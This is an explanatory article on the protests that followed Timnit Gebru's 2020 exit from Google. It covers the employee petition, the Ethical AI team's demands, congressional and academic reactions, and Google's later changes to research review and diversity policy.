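# Protests after Timnit Gebru's exit from Google: the petition, the team's demands and the letter from Congress

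## How Gebru left Google and what was in dispute

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people. Until 2 December 2020 she co-led the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in Google's research division. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Three protests followed within two weeks: a petition that thousands of Google employees and outside supporters signed, a list of demands from her own team, and a letter from nine members of Congress to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. All three stemmed from a thirteen-day dispute that began with a research paper.

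### Gebru, the team and the managers above them

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and took a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She cofounded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. Her best-known study before Google was Gender Shades (2018), written with Joy Buolamwini of MIT. They tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found them nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. The study embarrassed Microsoft, which owned one of the services and employed Gebru at the time, but it caused her little trouble. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, recounts that a Microsoft product manager quizzed her about it, and that the company's research lab then promoted the press coverage on its homepage.

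Margaret Mitchell started the Ethical AI team in late 2017 and brought in Gebru, who arrived in September 2018, as co-lead. The team mainly did research, but its members also pushed other parts of Google to change their products. One member spoke quietly with an engineer on Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails and tended to refer to engineers as "he". The feature later dropped gendered pronouns. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators devised "model cards", short summaries of where an AI model works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade the company to limit its face recognition service to public figures and sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold far broader services. Google had other groups working on what it called responsible AI, but according to Simonite they were closer to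 the company's business priorities and the Ethical AI team was more independent.

Gebru and Mitchell both reported to Samy Bengio, a director at Google AI. Simonite calls Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google Research, Gebru's boss's boss in late 2018. By November 2020, Megan Kacholia, vice president of engineering at Google Research, seems to have ranked between Bengio and Dean, who reported to Pichai. In NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), Gebru said the meeting about her paper came from "my manager's manager", and she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia gave the order there.

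### The paper

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Bender had not, but according to CNN's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, she sent Gebru an outline within two days, and a month later they had submitted a finished paper to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022) names the paper's seven authors, five of whom worked at Google: Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

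*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier findings rather than new experiments to argue for caution about ever larger language models. Training them takes a lot of energy. The paper cites an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one model by a method that also searches for the best design, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The training text comes largely from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, and there is too much of it for anyone to document or check for racist and sexist language. Building bigger models also takes money and talent away from other kinds of research. And because the output is fluent, people read meaning into it that the system never had. The title compares the model to a parrot for this reason, and calls it "stochastic" because it strings words together by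 probability.

None of this was very new, and one academic who saw the submitted draft told Simonite it was "middle of the road". But the subject was closely tied to Google's main business. CNN reported that Google was by then using a language model of this kind in nearly all English-language searches.

### From the order to retract to the message of 2 December

On Thursday 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to either retract the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues from it, and gave her until 27 November.

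Gebru wanted to know who objected to the paper and why. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing its supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document's unnamed writers complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology. They also claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. They suggested no specific edits. On November 27, Gebru sent a six-page response titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", because she didn't know whom she was answering. On Monday, Kacholia replied asking her to confirm that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed.

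The next day, 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review for future research. According to CNN, she also asked for meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. Simonite writes that if Google refused, Gebru would leave once she had made sure her team would not be too unsettled.

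The other email went to "Brain Women and Allies", an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them, and that only about 14% of that year's hires in the organization were women. She described the order to retract a paper and the secret feedback as a way of silencing people like her. She also advised readers to consider pressure from outside the company, citing the Congressional Black Caucus as a body that had made tech firms publish their diversity figures.

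Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December, while Gebru was on a road trip in Texas. Gebru first heard of the reply when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found the email in her personal inbox. Google had cut off her work account. Kacholia rejected the conditions, wrote that Google respected Gebru's decision to leave, and told her "we are accepting your resignation", a line that Screenshot's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?* quoted from Gebru's tweets. Kacholia added that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed because parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

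### Two accounts

Dean emailed his account to Google's researchers on 3 December and posted it publicly the next day. He and Gebru both say that the paper had gone to the conference before managers objected, that Kacholia and Dean decided against it, and that Gebru answered with conditions and raised the prospect of leaving. Neither disputes that Google rejected the conditions. They disagree about the quality of the paper, whether she broke the rules, and whether she resigned.

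Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for publication review, its internal check of research before staff may publish it. Gebru denies that there was any such requirement. She told CNN that her team had looked at 140 recent papers and found that most had passed review within a day, and the team later published a rebuttal of Dean. Both claims can be true if the rule existed but hardly anyone followed it, in which case lateness does not explain much about why Google rejected the paper. By Dean's own account, someone at Google had approved the paper for submission before a second group of reviewers turned it down. Simonite reports that Gebru had also told Dean about the draft in October, and that he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

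Dean said the paper fell short of Google's bar because it "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making large models more energy-efficient and reducing their bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* compared this with a draft that Bender supplied. The draft had 128 references. It mentioned several efforts to shrink models and cut their computing costs, and others to measure bias, but its authors argued that these were not enough. Dean may still have been right that particular papers were missing, but authors normally fix such omissions in revision. Gebru had asked what to revise, and Bender said she was open to adding some papers. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's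 reviewers later accepted the paper.

If the Google authors had accepted Kacholia's alternative and removed their names, the same text with the same gaps could still have appeared. In the public version of his email, which AFP (2020) quoted, Dean wrote that the gaps "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it". That is a more modest objection than calling the paper unfit to publish, and it fits the order better. The paper came out in March 2021 under four names, with a note that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove theirs. One of the four is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in February.

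The dispute over whether Gebru was fired or resigned centers on the wording of her email to Kacholia, which had not been published when Data Center Dynamics covered the story. In Dean's paraphrase, Gebru wrote that if Google did not meet her demands "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru's own paraphrase, as Alabama Public Radio reported it, was that she would talk to her manager about "a last date". In a tweet reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she wrote "I hadn't resigned" and said she had asked for conditions first and planned to return to the matter after her vacation. Mitchell, who had received a copy of the email, tweeted that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation", according to TNW.

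These versions are closer than the argument around them suggests. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reports that Gebru told Bloomberg she had said she would resign after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns. Whatever word she used for it, she did make a conditional statement about leaving. Dean took the condition as met once Google refused her terms, while Gebru saw her email as the start of a negotiation that never happened.

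Kacholia's message makes it hard to call this a plain resignation. Gebru had left the date open and asked for time, but Google made her exit immediate and gave her conduct on a mailing list as the reason. Even if she had given notice, which she denies, Google did more than accept it when it cut the notice short over something else she had done. In her first tweets, Gebru blamed her email to the list and said Dean had fired her. Two weeks later she told NPR that her "best guess" was that managers had been looking for a reason, because she spoke up and because of the kinds of papers she wanted to write. In June 2021, Simonite still found it unclear who had decided to stop the paper and why Gebru's resistance led to such a quick exit. Google still maintained that she had resigned.

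### The 2018 walkout

Employees who supported Gebru had a precedent. On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers walked out worldwide, a week after The New York Times reported that the company had paid $90 million in severance to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. Gebru, two months into her job, was among them. The organizers published their demands in the press under their own names. They wanted an end to forced arbitration, under which employees had to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court; a commitment to end pay inequality; a public report on sexual harassment; a better process for reporting misconduct; and an employee representative, along with a diversity chief who answered directly to the chief executive. In February 2019 Google announced that it would end forced arbitration for its employees. It wrote a harassment report but did not publish it, promised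 to improve the reporting process, and did not grant the employee representative or have the diversity chief report directly to the chief executive. By that July four of the seven main organizers had left, and two of them said Google had retaliated against them. Their network, Google Walkout for Real Change, continued without them. In December 2020 the people who ran its account on the publishing site Medium used the account to launch the petition for Gebru, as alphabetworkers reported within days in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*.

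## The petition and the statements of Google Walkout for Real Change

Google Walkout for Real Change published the petition on Medium on 3 December 2020, the day after Gebru lost access to her work account. In its opening lines, which Gizmodo Australia quoted, the signers declared solidarity with her and blamed her exit on "unprecedented research censorship". According to TechTarget, the organizers called her exit "a retaliatory firing" and wrote that she had faced racism at Google.

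### Three demands

A student group, No Tech For Tyrants, in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, later reprinted the demands in full. In short, they were:

1. Dean, Kacholia and everyone else involved in the decision should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how managers came to reject the paper.
2. Google should explain the decision publicly, to its users and to academic researchers.
3. Google Research should make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom" and give clear guidelines on how it would review research.

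The petition's demands were mild given how angry it was. The organizers did not ask Google to rehire Gebru, apologize to her or discipline anyone. Dean and Kacholia could have met the first demand in an afternoon. The third demand would have changed the most, but the organizers set no deadline and named nobody outside Google to judge whether it had complied.

They appealed instead to two of Google's own documents, its Research Philosophy and its AI Principles. The AI Principles, from 2018, set out seven rules and listed uses of AI that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped that list when it rewrote the principles in February 2025. The change had little to do with research papers, but it shows that people who rely on such promises have little power to enforce them.

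Google declined to comment on the petition, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*.

### Who signed

Employees signed the petition through an internal Google link. Everyone else, according to alphabetworkers, emailed the name and affiliation they wanted on the published list. The organizers preferred institutional addresses but did not require them.

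The employee count is more reliable than the outside count, because signing that way presumably required access to Google's internal systems. The outside count depends on how people described themselves in an email, and it combines academics, campaigners and people who worked at other technology companies.

Both counts grew fast. Data Center Dynamics reported the lowest figures, and The Hill's *Google denies firing AI expert over memo criticizing company* reported higher ones on 4 December. Later figures come from VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), an interview with Gebru in VentureBeat's *Timnit Gebru*, and the students' page.

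| Date | Google employees | Outside supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 December 2020 | 415 | 521 | Data Center Dynamics |
| 4 December | over 700 | over 1,000 | The Hill |
| 4 December, later count | over 1,400 | 1,900 | MIT Technology Review |
| 7 December | 1,600 | over 2,600 | VentureBeat |
| About 10 December | over 2,000 | over 3,700 | VentureBeat |
| 15 December | over 2,600 | about 4,300 | MIT Technology Review |
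| Undated, after Mitchell's dismissal in February 2021 | 2,695 | 4,302 | No Tech For Tyrants |

Reports from 4 December disagree on how many Google employees had signed the petition. Kahn reports more than 1,400 signers by midmorning in California, nearly 600 of whom worked at Google. MIT Technology Review gives 1,400 as the number of Google employees alone.

The organizers also seem to have updated the two lists separately. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* gives 2,040 employees and 2,658 outsiders, about 400 more employees than VentureBeat had on 7 December but hardly any more outsiders. The number of outsiders then rose by a thousand within days. The count for any one day is therefore approximate, but nearly everyone who signed had done so within two weeks.

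NDTV (2021) put Google's workforce at 135,000, so about 2% of employees signed. That is far fewer than the 20,000 who joined the 2018 walkout, but the walkout was about sexual misconduct and pay across the whole company, while this dispute began with the publication rules of one research division. Some employees also took a visible risk by signing. Data Center Dynamics named two of them, Alex Hanna and Mark Díaz, both researchers under Dean. The share of Google Research employees who signed would be a better measure of how much trust Dean had lost, but the published counts do not list them separately.

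Some people who didn't sign the petition didn't side with management either. Simonite found people at Google who thought Gebru had behaved inappropriately for a corporate researcher but still considered the company's response clumsy.

Outside Google, Andrew Ng tried to support both Gebru and Dean. Ng, who had helped found Google Brain with Dean, wrote in *Values for the AI Community, Part 3* that Gebru was "a tireless champion of diversity and fairness in AI" and that her work on face recognition had influenced many researchers and companies. He also called Dean a friend who had built a world-class engineering organization, and said he had seen him speak up for diversity when nobody else in the room did. This is evidence about Dean's character from someone who knew him well, but it does not address whether Dean was right to stop the paper or how Google treated its authors.

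### The rebuttal of Dean's account

By the weekend, Dean's email was public, and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had said in a post recorded by alphabetworkers that he stood by her and that he and his team were "stunned". Nobody had consulted Bengio about her exit. On Monday 7 December, Google Walkout for Real Change published a second letter, in which Google employees contradicted Dean on several points.

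They wrote that a subject-matter expert and Bengio had approved the paper, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered PubApprove, Google's publication review system. VentureBeat dates the approval to September, but Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October and received approval the next day. October fits better, since Gebru only approached Bender in September and they took about a month to finish the paper.

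Dean had said that Google required two weeks for review. The letter also cited data on internal reviews, in which most took place right before a paper's deadline and 41% took place after it. If these figures are right, Gebru's paper was reviewed earlier, relative to its deadline, than about two in five of the others. However, the employees gathered the data themselves, and the press reports do not give the number of papers on subjects as delicate for Google as this one.

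The employees' points about revision weaken Dean's account more. The authors received no written feedback and could not discuss the objections with the people who raised them. The final version for the conference was not due for more than a month, which was ample time to add the research that Dean found missing. Whoever decided against the paper either did not consider this or had objections that new references would not have resolved.

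### Pichai's memo and the meeting that Croak moderated

Pichai answered on Wednesday 9 December with a memo to all staff, which Axios obtained. He wrote that he had heard the reaction to Gebru's departure "loud and clear", that it had "seeded doubts" and led some people to question their place at Google, and that he was sorry for that. He promised a review of what led to her exit and of how Google could have "led a more respectful process". CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* noted that he called her exit neither a firing nor a resignation.

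Pichai apologized for the doubts that Gebru's exit had raised among the employees who watched it. On Twitter, Gebru summed up his message as an apology for how it had played out but not, so far, for what Google had done to her. According to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire*, she also wrote that the memo contained "no plans for accountability" and "further gaslighting". Pichai had said the review would consider, among other things, ways to de-escalate such conflicts. Gebru told VentureBeat that his comments played to the trope of the angry Black woman, and called them "dehumanizing".

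Other critics said that Google had promised to do better many times before, and that Pichai had neither repaired the harm nor held anyone responsible. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after raising complaints there, told Axios that Pinterest had put out almost the same memo about its Black employees. She also objected to the coverage, including Axios', for treating Pichai's memo as an olive branch when she considered it public relations.

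They had a point about accountability, since Pichai committed only to a review, not to any action that might follow from it. When the review ended in February 2021, Dean expressed much the same regret as Pichai, in similar words. He wrote in an email, quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), that the affair had "led some to question their place here".

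A few days after Gebru's exit, Google held a meeting that seems, at least formally, to answer the petition's first demand. Marian Croak, a Black vice president of engineering, moderated the discussion, in which researchers and the Black Googlers Network faced Dean and Kacholia. Simonite writes that Gebru had mentioned the paper to Croak that autumn and that Croak had asked for a copy, which Gebru never got the chance to send.

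Both managers named in the petition attended. But the signers had asked for everyone involved in the decision to meet with the Ethical AI team and explain it. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) covers the event in one sentence. It does not report whether the "researchers" included members of the team, although that seems likely, whether the people who wrote the anonymous feedback came, or what Dean and Kacholia explained, if anything.

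Google met the petition's first demand only in form, at best. On 16 December the team sent Google's leaders its own list of demands, which suggests that Google's response was not enough. The nearest thing to the public account sought in the petition's second demand was still Dean's email, which did not identify the reviewers.

### Boycotts and resignations

AI conferences depend on volunteers to review submitted papers, and by 7 December some who supported Gebru were refusing to review papers from Google until it changed its stance on her. Google contributed more papers to AI research conferences than any other organization in the world, so a broad refusal could have hurt it. However, VentureBeat does not report how many reviewers refused, and a conference can usually find another reviewer for a paper.

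The conferences also had close ties to Google. NeurIPS, the largest of them, opened that week, and its general chair, Hugo Larochelle, led Google Brain's Montreal team. He praised Gebru's past work and her part in founding Black in AI, but did not answer a question about what the affair meant for corporate influence on research.

No Tech For Tyrants started the #RecruitMeNot pledge after Google had also dismissed Mitchell. Students who joined it promised not to work for Google or let it recruit them until it had "truly met" the demands of Google Walkout for Real Change. The counter on the pledge's page stood at 719, but it is unknown how many of those people would have received a job offer from Google.

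In late December, HBCU 20x20, a job network for students and graduates of historically Black colleges and universities, ended its partnership with Google. Its immediate reason was another case, that of April Curley, a Black diversity recruiter who had left Google in September. Curley had just publicly described her treatment there and accused the company of deliberately overlooking students from these colleges. Google disputes her account. The network's founder, Nicole Tinson, evidently had more than one case in mind, because she wrote that the company "continues to oust/disrespect Black people", as alphabetworkers (2020) reported in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*.

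In May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support underrepresented researchers, gave up funding from Google. Members of the AnitaB and GHC community petitioned AnitaB.org, an organization for women in computing, to follow the three groups' example and end its own sponsorship deal with Google. The petition drew 469 supporters.

Two engineers resigned. One was David Baker, a director who worked on user safety. He announced in a letter dated 5 January 2021 that he would leave on 19 January after more than 16 years, according to KTVZ's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit* (2021). He wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". The letter also told colleagues that they could not claim to believe in diversity and ignore the absence of so many voices, according to the Tribune's *Two Google engineers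 resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*.

Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, announced his resignation on Twitter on 3 February. He said Google's mistreatment of Gebru and Curley had crossed a red line he had written down when he took the job. Google declined to comment on the resignations and, NDTV reported, referred to its earlier statements about restoring employees' trust.

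Two departures make no difference to staffing at a company of Google's size, though it rarely loses a director with 16 years' service. More employees organized than quit. The Alphabet Workers Union went public in January 2021 and had more than 800 members within a month. It lists Gebru's dismissal among the reasons for its founding.

### From Google to conferences, universities and lawmakers

Bruce Hahne, the former Google employee who writes alphabetworkers, supported the petition and credited it with keeping the story in the news, but thought it was addressed to the wrong party. Within days of the launch, he wrote that all three demands amounted to "Google, do better", as the walkout's demands had in 2018. He did not believe that a company like Google could reform itself because people asked, and he wanted outsiders to make threats "with real teeth".

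Hahne had three ideas. Pension funds could explore a shareholder lawsuit like the one Pinterest investors had just filed over discrimination at that company. Historically Black colleges could warn their students about Google. Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who represented the area around Google's headquarters in Congress, could speak out. By 23 December he counted two of the three as done, because of HBCU 20x20 and the congressional letter. This slightly overstated the progress, because HBCU 20x20 is not a college and other members of Congress led the letter.

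He also complained that no labor or affinity group inside Google had visibly helped, and was almost certain that former employees ran the petition alone. The second claim looks too strong, because somebody with inside access must have set up the internal link. The Black Googlers Network also faced Dean and Kacholia at Croak's meeting, though Hahne knew of no public statement from the group.

His main objection is stronger, and the organizers moved in the direction he wanted. In March 2021 Google Walkout for Real Change published "The Future Must Be Ethical: #MakeAIEthical", which appealed to people outside the company. According to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*, the organizers asked academic conferences to reject papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliate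 against ethics researchers. They criticized universities for depending on money from Google and other large technology companies, and for sharing so many faculty with Google. They also asked state and national lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protections.

FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability that had accepted Gebru's paper, suspended Google as a sponsor before the letter appeared. Some academics also acted individually. Simonite reports that Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, who studies AI's effects on society, refused $60,000 in Google funding because of how the company had treated the Ethical AI team.

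Days before her exit, Gebru had raised the harder problem of whistleblower law by asking on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect people who speak out about AI ethics. Whistleblowers Blog's *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* quotes Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, as calling existing law "totally insufficient". Katyal argued that trade secrets and copyright can keep the workings of an AI system hidden, so the public may depend on insiders to learn of its faults. But most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, and Gebru and her co-authors had not accused Google of one.

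California's Silenced No More Act, for which Ozoma campaigned, has filled part of this gap since January 2022. It bars employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop workers from talking about unlawful harassment or discrimination. The law would protect someone in Gebru's position who wanted to describe racism at work, but not someone who wanted to publish a paper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would bar employers from retaliating against workers who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

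California passed its own narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who handle critical safety risks at developers of the most powerful models if they report a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a warning about biased training text and carbon emissions would not qualify.

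## The Ethical AI team's letter of demands and what Google did

On 16 December 2020, Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, sent Google's leaders a list of demands on the team's behalf. The six-page letter, titled "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research", went to Pichai, Dean and Kacholia, according to Computing's *Google's internal fight over Timnit Gebru case escalates*. Bloomberg obtained a copy first, and NPR, CNN, Reuters and VentureBeat also saw it. VentureBeat dates the letter to about a week after Gebru's exit, but Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported it in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* on the day Hanna sent it, two weeks after the exit.

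The Ethical AI team was far smaller than the group of employees who signed the petition, but it asked for much more. It wanted new managers, a job offer for Gebru and clearer publication rules by a fixed date. It also endorsed letters of support for Gebru from Google's Black Researchers group and a diversity working group.

A dozen researchers could damage Google's reputation, even though they could not hurt its business by stopping work. Google had held the team up as an example for more than three years, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, and had given Gebru a diversity award in the fall of 2019. The researchers now told Pichai that their work could not continue without "swift and structural changes".

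### The reporting chain

The team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its reporting chain. Its members accused her of excluding Bengio, Gebru's direct manager, from the decision to dismiss Gebru, according to The Business Standard's *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. "We have lost trust in her as a leader", they wrote.

Kacholia was Bengio's manager. Bengio supported the team but could do little to protect it if she could order a paper withdrawn and end someone's employment without consulting him. She could have done the same to anyone else on the team.

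The researchers also wanted Bengio to stay as their manager. They warned that companies sometimes use reorganizations to move employees who have organized or spoken up "into new roles and managerial relationships". If they had asked only for Kacholia's removal, Google could have complied by moving the whole team away from both managers. Google made that move anyway two months later.

On 18 February 2021 Google put ten teams, with about 100 researchers, under Marian Croak, the vice president who had moderated the December meeting. A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that Kacholia would no longer oversee the Ethical AI researchers. The team had asked for this, but it also lost Bengio, and Croak was now the only manager between it and Dean, who had publicly defended Gebru's removal.

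Bengio resigned on 6 April. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. The reorganization had reduced his responsibilities, which may have been one reason he left, but he did not say so.

Several team members learned that Croak would be their new boss from a Bloomberg story the night before the announcement, VentureBeat found. Google's blog post and video about the change did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or rebuilding trust, which the team had asked for in December. Croak called for a "more diplomatic" conversation about AI ethics. She was an engineer who had done pioneering work on internet telephony, but Axios noted that none of her work dealt directly with ethical AI. Gebru said she had admired Croak and confided in her, and found it "incredibly hurtful"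 to see her legitimize what Dean and his subordinates had done.

It is less clear that Google meant the reorganization as retaliation. A source told VentureBeat that it made sense to put the company's scattered fairness teams under one leader, and that Google had discussed this before Gebru left. The same source doubted that the reorganization would bring funding. It is also uncertain whether the letter got Kacholia removed. VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell* reports that a Google spokesperson gave no details when asked what the company had done to meet the team's demands. Google later said that its diversity policy changes that month reflected the organization's needs and were not a response to any particular team.

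### An apology, a job offer and the word "resignation"

The team wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologize to Gebru, and wanted Google to offer her a position "at a higher level" than her old one. Members met with any leader who would listen, and Mitchell drafted an apology for Dean to use, but Gebru never returned.

Dean apologized in an email to staff on 19 February. He wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and "for that, I am sorry". He acknowledged what Gebru's exit had meant to women in technology, to Black people and to others who care about responsible AI. NDTV's *Google Artificial Intelligence Chief Apologises For Researcher's Acrimonious Exit* pointed out that he did not apologize to Gebru herself. His apology covered how Google had handled the matter and did not reverse the decision. Press accounts of that week mention no apology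 from Kacholia.

Dean was still criticizing the paper that same day. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a recording of a staff meeting where he said that Google wanted research on topics such as AI's environmental costs, but objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when more accurate figures existed. Gebru defended the citation and said it was "a really bad look" for Google to attack a paper that so many of its peers had cited. An error that large would be serious, though the figure came from earlier work.

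After the affair, Dean's approval rating among his staff on diversity and inclusion was 62%, down 27 percentage points in a year, according to an internal poll that Bloomberg saw.

The researchers also asked managers to stop calling Gebru's exit a resignation. They said this description was "gaslighting" and had harmed her and Google's Black community, according to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*. Google never withdrew the claim, though it began to use more neutral words. Dean's February email referred to her "exit", and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says only that "a prominent researcher left Google".

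### The inquiry and earlier complaints

The team asked Google to explain the dismissal. Google's legal department investigated with outside lawyers, and members of Congress asked about the inquiry in December. On 19 February, the company told employees that the inquiry was over, but it declined to say what the inquiry had found. The team was still waiting for an explanation.

The researchers wanted a second inquiry, into how Google handled employees' complaints about working conditions. Gebru and Mitchell had been complaining for two years. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, they met with Dean in late 2018 and raised allegations that a researcher in his division had sexually harassed people at another institution. They also told him that women got lower positions than less qualified men. Dean said he would look into the allegations but disputed that women were systematically placed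 too low.

About a month later he put the accused man in charge of a major new research project, then dismissed him in July 2019 for "leadership issues". Google says it began investigating as soon as it received the reports about the other institution, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg are inaccurate.

In February 2021, Google promised more staff to work on keeping employees and new procedures for sensitive departures, but it did not announce a review of how it handled complaints. These measures might have made Gebru's last week at Google less abrupt, but they would have done little about the complaints she and Mitchell had raised in 2018.

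### Publication review and research integrity

The team's letter set one firm deadline, giving Google until the end of March 2021 to clarify its review process for sensitive topics, an extra check on top of the standard publication review. Three employees told Reuters that the process had begun in June 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The topics included China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, which was a large part of what the team studied.

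Dean conceded at the February staff meeting that the process "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through review. She promised that everyone would have it by the end of June, three months after the team's deadline, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

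Other researchers had run into the same problem. On 8 February Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of a paper on how language models can leak their training data, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. He wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made him and his co-authors delete their finding that a model had leaked copyrighted material. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they were correcting legal terms. That could explain why they objected to a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not why they changed "concerns" to "considerations".

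In a memo that same month, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in decisions about sensitive research. Some researchers told Bloomberg that lawyers had become too involved in their work.

Google reported in its 2021 progress update that it had revised the review process "to increase consistency and transparency". But when Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) asked whether the process had changed, the company declined to say. Hanna, who worked under the process until she left Google in February 2022, called it "arbitrary" and said a paper's outcome depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Her account covers the months after the promised changes, but it is one person's experience, and Google published no figures to compare it with.

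The researchers also wanted a public guarantee that they could do honest research on subjects close to Google's business, such as large language models and JFT-300, an in-house image dataset. They wrote that their work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". Google's leaders expressed support for the idea, mostly in internal messages. Pichai promised employees that he would support independent research, and Ghahramani told the February meeting that Google had to accept the discomfort of self-critical work. Neither statement gave researchers a way to contest a decision to block a paper.

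A study of self-driving cars shows how much a guarantee would have had to change. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use data from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to test whether software detects pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. Legal discussions held up the project for months, and her exit interrupted it. Waymo said in 2021 that the study had resumed, but that Waymo would review the results before deciding whether the researchers could publish them.

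In 2021, a council of senior Google executives decided that research on language models could "continue cautiously" but that no such model should launch without a full review under the AI Principles. This gave the company a useful check on its products but did not protect researchers who criticized them.

### Racial literacy training and diversity goals

The team called for racial literacy training for Google's leaders and wrote that "the toxicity" toward people of color in the research division "needs to stop". Google's measures of 19 February did not include the training. Johnson said instead that the AI organization would hire a consulting firm for its first racial equity audit, an examination of how its work and workplace affect people of different races. She expected the audit to produce recommendations "that are going to be pretty hard".

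Google also announced that it would judge executives at vice-president level and above partly on diversity and inclusion goals. Axios reported that the goals would affect the executives' pay, while NDTV and VentureBeat wrote that they would count toward performance evaluations. Both may be right, since evaluations often affect pay, but a direct link to pay would have been a stronger commitment. Google also promised to double the number of staff who work on retaining employees, and later reported that it had more than doubled it.

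It is unclear whether Google still uses the executive evaluations. On 5 February 2025 Fiona Cicconi, Alphabet's chief people officer, told employees that Google would no longer set "aspirational" hiring goals. Reuters' *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets* (2025) connects the evaluations to Gebru's exit but does not report whether Google ended them. Google was also reviewing other diversity programs, partly because it is a federal contractor and President Trump had issued orders against such programs. It had already dropped a sentence about its commitment to diversity from its annual report. Google could still evaluate executives on how they treat their teams, but without hiring goals it has fewer targets to hold them to.

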